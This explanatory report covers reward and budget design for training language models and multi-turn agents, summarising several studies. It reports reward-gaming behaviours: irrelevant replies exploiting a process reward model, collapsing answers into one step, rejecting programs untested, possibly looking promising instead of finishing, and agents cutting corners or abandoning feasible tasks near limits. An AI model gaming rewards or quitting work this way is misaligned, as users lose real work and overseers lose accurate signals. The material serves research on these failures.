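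Around step 270, the model began to give irrelevant replies such as "Thank you." or no reply at all. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the process reward model, which scores each step without information about whether another step will follow. With the minimum in place, rewarding correct final answers on a tenth of the problems raised the average test score to 53.3.

The way an algorithm calculates advantages can also introduce a hidden step penalty. In one version of their algorithm, Cheng and colleagues subtracted the average step score of the other answers from every step. If that average is 0.1, an answer with ten steps loses 1 in total and an answer with one step loses 0.1. The model learned to write each answer as one very long step. They fixed this by spreading the subtraction over tokens and dividing by the maximum answer length, which is the same for every answer.

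Even checking the final result doesn't always prevent padding. In a run with doubled step scores, some long, repetitive answers passed the check. A few of them had reached the length limit, and presumably passed because the correct result appeared before the cutoff. The model learned to repeat itself, and training collapsed within five updates.

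## Budgets for language-model agents that act over many turns

A language model can also act as an agent that takes many turns to complete a task, such as fixing a bug in a program. On each turn it writes text and usually calls a tool, such as a web search. A surrounding program, called a *harness*, runs the tool and returns the result. The whole task is one episode, which ends when the agent declares that it has finished, when the environment ends it (for instance because the agent reached its goal in a game), or when the agent uses up its budget of turns, tokens, tool calls or time.

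### What each ending rewards

Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 for a correct result and 0 otherwise, with no discounting. It gains nothing by finishing early, so it may use as many turns as the harness allows. A penalty for each turn gives it a reason to stop sooner. If each turn reduces the reward by 0.01 and a hard task needs 30 more turns, the penalty for continuing is 0.3, so the agent should continue only if its chance of success is above 30%, even though a user might well want it to try at 10%.

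An agent may stop too soon even when extra work carries no penalty, if that work doesn't raise its reward. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Verdict*, trained an agent to judge whether competition programs were correct, with tools for running its own tests. In a trial run, they rewarded it only for the right verdict. About 85% of the training programs were wrong, so it could do well by rejecting programs untested. Its tool calls fell from 4.9 per episode to less than one, and its accuracy on new programs stayed between 56% and 58%. They then gave only 0.05 for a correct rejection and another 0.75 for finding an input that made the program fail.

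An agent that handles the finishing rule badly may never stop on its own. In *FrogNano*, Kim, Shi and colleagues (2026) first gave a small coding model a harness with a dedicated "finish" action. About 96% of its episodes reached the turn limit, often because it never submitted its work. When they switched to a simpler harness, in which any reply without a tool call ends the episode, the share of real software problems the model solved rose from 8.3% to 37.2%. The new harness also had different tools, so the ending rule may explain only part of the gain. A much larger model solved 66.5% with either harness.

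Limits also account for many failures when researchers test agents. *Aegis* (2025) allowed 20 turns and 20,000 tokens per task. Running out of turns or tokens caused 45% of failures on retail tasks and 83% on customer-management tasks, although every task was solvable within the limits. But a larger budget doesn't always help. In *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), agents had 5 million tokens to turn a language model's abilities into a cheaper tool, and they used up all their tokens in 21 of 60 episodes. The researchers repeated those 21 without the cutoff. Some results improved substantially, but the number of tools that fell clearly short of the original model only dropped from 48 to 47.

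### Writing the budget into the task

An agent can plan how to use its budget only if it knows what the budget is. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (Lamb, Golinski and colleagues, Apple and the University of Oxford, 2026) made the budget part of the state. The opening prompt gave the total, and the harness added the remaining amount to every later observation. This extends time-awareness to any resource. An action that uses k units reduces the remaining budget from b to b − k. With a budget of 20 steps, for example, the agent would read after its sixth step that 14 remained.

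They tested three kinds of budget:

- A step budget charges 1 for each turn, however much the agent does in it.
- A tool-call budget charges for every call.
- A token budget charges for everything the model writes, including its reasoning, but not for the results it gets back.

Five calls in one turn therefore use 1 unit of the first kind of budget and 5 units of the second. The prompt included advice for the agent suited to each kind.

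The researchers trained two Qwen3.5 models, with 4 billion and 9 billion parameters. The main environment was AppWorld, where agents complete everyday tasks in simulated apps by writing Python code. The other was BabyAI, a text-based grid where an agent moves and handles objects. Each trained agent learned to manage one resource in one environment, with six different budgets. The larger model's step budgets in AppWorld ranged from 10 to 29.

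The learning algorithm was Dr. GRPO, which compares each episode with others in its group. All eight episodes in a group had the same task and the same budget, so an episode with a 10-step budget was never compared with one that had a 29-step budget. Under most of the reward rules, the agent could continue past its budget during training, up to a fixed limit of 40 or 50 turns, so the budget affected the reward without ending the episode.

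### Ten ways to treat overspending

Let R be 1 for success and 0 for failure. Let x be the agent's spending divided by its budget, and let o be the excess, which is x − 1 over budget and 0 within it. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The table gives the returns for an agent with a budget of 20 steps that would take either 10 steps (x = 0.5) or 30 steps (x = 1.5) to reach its result:

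| Rule | Return | Success in 10 steps | Failure in 10 steps | Success in 30 steps | Failure in 30 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut off at the budget | R at the cutoff | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Zero for overspending | R if x ≤ 1, otherwise 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 for overspending | R if x ≤ 1, otherwise −1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Linear, on the excess | R − min(o, 1)/2 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| Linear, on all spending | R − min(x/2, 1) | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.25 | −0.75 |
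| Sigmoid, on the excess | R + 1 − 2σ(2o) | 1 | 0 | 0.54 | −0.46 |
| Sigmoid, on all spending | R − σ(2(x − 1)) | 0.73 | −0.27 | 0.27 | −0.73 |
| Exponential | R × e^(−2o) | 1 | 0 | 0.37 | 0 |
| Learned price (at its maximum, Λ = 1) | R, minus Λ if x > 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Learned price plus linear (at its maximum, Λ = 0.5) | R − min(o, 1)/2, minus Λ if x > 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | −0.75 |

Under the −1 rule, an agent gets 0 if it fails within the budget and −1 if it succeeds after exceeding it. Suppose the agent has one step left in a 20-step budget but needs two, one to complete the work and one to declare that it has finished. If it declares completion now, it fails and gets 0. If it completes the work first, it succeeds on step 21 and gets −1, so it should give up. With the linear penalty on the excess, it gets 0.975 for the same late success, so it should continue.

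The −1 rule can also discourage an agent that still has a chance of finishing in time. Under a token budget, the agent can't be sure how long its next step will be. If that step has a probability p of completing the task within the budget and otherwise takes the agent over it, trying is worth

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

Trying is then better than giving up only if p is above 1/2. Under the zero rule, trying is worth p, so any chance of success makes it better than giving up.

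The penalty grows linearly once an agent exceeds its budget and stops growing at twice the budget. It adapts DAPO's length penalty to budgets of any size.

With a learned penalty, Λ depends on how often the agent exceeds its budget. Each budget has its own penalty, which starts at zero, rises when more than 5% of episodes at that budget exceed it, and falls when fewer do. For the larger model, if 45% of episodes exceed the budget, the penalty rises by 0.06 × (0.45 − 0.05) = 0.024 per update. Separate penalties prevent the agent from making up for frequent overruns on tight budgets by staying within generous ones. The penalty is capped so that a success over budget never returns less than a failure within budget.

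A fixed penalty for exceeding the budget has no effect on its own when all eight episodes in a group exceed it. The penalty lowers every return by the same amount, so it cancels when the algorithm subtracts the group average. If all eight episodes also fail the task, as may happen with tight budgets early in training, the agent learns nothing from the group. Adding a penalty that grows linearly with the overrun solves this in most cases, because the episodes that exceed the budget least get the highest returns.

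### Which rules worked best

Lamb and colleagues measured how often agents succeeded within their budget. They also measured what they call *compliance*, which is how often agents finished within their budget without being cut off, whether or not they succeeded.

Agents that were told their budget still often failed to complete tasks within it. Before training, with 36 steps available in AppWorld, the larger model succeeded within its budget 37% of the time and the smaller one 19%. Training on task success alone helped, but compliance with the budget remained weak. The better budget rules improved both success and compliance.

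This table compares success within budget across eight experiments (two model sizes, each with three kinds of budget in AppWorld and one in BabyAI). The shortfall is the average gap to the best rule at each budget, in percentage points:

| Rule | Best at a given budget | Within 2 points of the best | Average shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned price plus linear | 10.8% | 38.8% | 2.92 |
| Zero for overspending | 12.4% | 39.8% | 3.33 |
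| Linear, on all spending | 11.6% | 39.3% | 3.75 |
| Sigmoid, on the excess | 20.1% | 36.9% | 3.82 |
| Sigmoid, on all spending | 14.0% | 39.2% | 4.31 |
| Exponential | 7.8% | 22.9% | 4.32 |
| −1 for overspending | 16.1% | 26.0% | 6.00 |
| Learned price | 3.1% | 26.0% | 7.46 |
| Cut off at the budget | 6.6% | 20.5% | 7.56 |
| Linear, on the excess | 3.1% | 6.5% | 14.01 |

The sigmoid penalty on the excess was most often the best rule, but the learned price with a linear penalty had the smallest average shortfall from the best rule. The much simpler zero rule did almost as well. The −1 rule generally produced the highest compliance, but its average shortfall was nearly twice that of the zero rule. The researchers suggest that the −1 rule may make agents hesitate near the limit, which fits the calculation above.

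Although the hard cutoff and the zero rule have identical returns in the first table, the cutoff did much worse because only the zero rule trains the agent on actions past the budget. Under the zero rule, an agent that exceeds its budget keeps going, and if another episode in its group succeeded in time, training makes its actions less likely, including those past the budget. Under the cutoff, the agent never acts past the budget, so it can comply perfectly during training without having learned to stop. The cutoff does save computing time.

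Small differences in the table are probably noise, since most comparisons used one training run per rule. When the researchers repeated training for two of the rules with new random seeds, results for the linear penalty on the excess varied by about ten points at intermediate budgets, and results for the sigmoid penalty varied by a few points.

Some agents also made more tool calls per turn when their budget was smaller. Under three of the better rules, the larger model made about 1.9 calls per turn with 10 steps, compared with 1.5 to 1.6 with 32 steps. After training on task success alone, it made about one call per turn at every budget. In one BabyAI episode with a budget of seven turns, an agent sent seven moves at once and finished in four turns.

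These skills carried over to budgets outside the training set. In AppWorld, the researchers tested the larger model with 4 to 36 steps, and the better rules kept their advantage, even on harder tasks with unfamiliar apps. On those tasks, success continued to rise beyond 29 steps, the largest budget in training. Without further training, the agents also adapted to ASTRA, a separate set of personal-assistant tasks, with budgets of 2 to 14 steps. Agents trained with the −1 rule remained among the most compliant.

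All of this evidence comes from one family of models in simulated environments, and each agent managed only one resource. The experiments also don't show how much of the improvement came from the advice in the prompts. No rule produced perfect compliance, so a deployed agent with a strict budget still needs a cutoff.

### Credit for work that was correct but unfinished

In 2026, Kim and colleagues instead gave a reward of 0.5 when a coding agent fixed a bug but reached a limit before declaring that it had finished. Such a fix can still pass tests that examine the code rather than the agent's final message. Correct and completed episodes received 1, and failures received 0. This gives the agent a reason to stop once the work is done, while still rewarding a late success more than a failure.

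They also charged for length, but only when the agent succeeded and finished. Beyond a free allowance of N tokens, a successful episode of n tokens earned

1 − α ln(n/N)

where α sets the strength of the penalty. This could conflict with the half credit. If α were 0.25, a completed episode of more than about 7.4 times the allowance would earn less than 0.5, so the agent would do better by running into a limit than by finishing. The penalty kept episodes from growing longer without noticeably reducing performance, but the researchers don't report a separate test of the half credit.

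Deng and colleagues gave a reward of 0 to episodes that ran out of tokens, but excluded those that ran out of time from training. Excluding the timeouts seems reasonable if busy computers cause the delays, but it also protects an agent whose own choices make it slow, much as leaving cut-off answers out of the loss does.

Their length penalty subtracted 0.6 from an episode's reward, but only if all of these were true:

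- The episode had earned at least 0.9.
- It was longer than three-quarters of the best-scoring episodes in its group.
- At least a quarter of the group shared the top score.

The last condition protects rare successes on hard problems. Even with these restrictions, the penalty could reduce useful work. When the researchers applied a length penalty continuously in a comparison run, the median response fell from 17,200 tokens to 12,900 and the median number of turns from 10 to 7. The agent's success rate at finding an input that broke a faulty program fell from 62.3% to 59.1%. The researchers therefore switched the penalty on and off during training, which shortened responses and avoided a late decline in reward that occurred without it.

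### Penalties for failed episodes

*Long-MDR* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) penalized some kinds of failure. Its agent researched questions by searching the web and inspecting images, and a second model scored its answers from 0 to 1. An unsuccessful episode lost 0.10 for each of three faults: stopping after fewer than three tool calls, using up the allowance for a turn without calling a tool or answering correctly, and repeatedly using stock phrases. A successful agent could take as few or as many turns as it needed, but it was still penalized for repeating searches.

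The reward could not fall below zero, so these penalties had no effect on an answer that scored 0. An agent with no chance of even a partly correct answer still lost no reward by giving up at once.

The researchers also increased the turn limit as the agent improved, from 25 to 50 and then 75. They argue that a weak agent mostly uses extra turns to continue searches that have already gone wrong. In a separate run with a 75-turn limit from the start, early results were no better than with 25, and performance later declined. As the limit rose in the main run, the average number of tool calls grew from 14.3 to 21.7 and test scores improved. The researchers also changed other parts of the training during the main run, so its results don't isolate the effect of the limit.

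### Scoring an episode before it ends

A developer can save computing time by cutting every training episode short, but then has to estimate the missing reward. In *Before the Rollout Ends*, Yao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) stopped a coding agent after 40 turns and had a judge model predict how well it would have done. The judge used a checklist for each task, with items such as whether the agent had found the right part of the code. Its score stood in for the missing reward, much as a critic's estimate does when an episode is truncated.

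The agent trained this way solved 51.6% of new problems, compared with 49.7% for one trained on complete episodes and 44.5% for the untrained model. Over the same number of training steps, the shorter episodes used 52.7% fewer tokens, including the judge's. This figure doesn't account for preparing the checklists, which required complete episodes with known test results.

When two episodes had different test results, the judge ranked them correctly only 60.9% of the time. The method may still have worked partly because it gave the agent more to learn from. Under ordinary training, 34.3% of groups were useless because every episode got the same test result, while the judge found the episodes too similar to rank in only 9.9% of groups. An agent trained on the first 40 turns of complete episodes, using the real test results, solved 49.8%, so the judge's scores seem to have mattered more than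 the shorter training data. The agent could learn to look promising at turn 40 instead of finishing its work, although that risk did not prevent the improvement here.

Early stopping can also save computing after training, when it no longer affects what the agent learns. *Doomed from the Start* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that predicts failure from a model's internal activity during its first few turns. The user chooses what share of the runs that would succeed should be allowed to finish, and the method sets its thresholds to match. With a target of 90%, it saved 1.5 to 8.8 times as much computing as the best method that checks only once.

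### Quitting early and carrying on too long

Some agents rush or give up as a limit approaches, even when they have enough room to finish. Fortune (2025) reported that researchers at the AI company Cognition had seen this in a model that tracked its own context window, the amount of text it can process at once. As the model neared its own estimate of the limit, it made quicker decisions and sometimes cut corners or left tasks unfinished. Anthropic, which makes the model, says in its prompting guide that its models may try to wrap up work near the limit. It recommends telling them if the harness will let them continue by summarising earlier text.

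*Lost in Context* (Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues, 2026) measured a related behaviour on Tower of Hanoi puzzles, in which a player moves a stack of disks between pegs. Models sometimes abandoned a puzzle on the grounds that the solution would be too long, although all the puzzles fitted within their token limits. Such cases made up between 5% and 73% of failures, depending on the model. Models whose output included this concern overestimated the tokens they needed by about 24%, while others underestimated them by 19%. Training on successful solutions that did not include the concern reduced it by more than half. Each puzzle required only one answer, so the figures may not apply to agents that work over many turns.

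Training could plausibly produce this habit, though none of this evidence tests that explanation. If a model received no reward whenever its context filled up, or was penalized for every extra token, wrapping up early would often have increased its reward. It might then keep doing so where the limit no longer applies.

The opposite error is also common. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recorded episodes from five leading models on four kinds of task, then replayed each episode up to a given turn and asked the model how much more budget it would need, or whether success was now impossible. On every kind of task, all five models underestimated how much more budget they would need more often than they overestimated it. In episodes that eventually failed, they still predicted success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. Stopping whenever a model judged success impossible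 would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens in failed episodes, but would have lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

Models can learn to make some of these judgements. After fine-tuning, a small model's accuracy at predicting whether it would succeed rose from 25.5% to about 90%. Predicting how much more of its budget it would use was harder. Even after further reinforcement learning, the model's predicted range contained the true amount at most 47% of the time.
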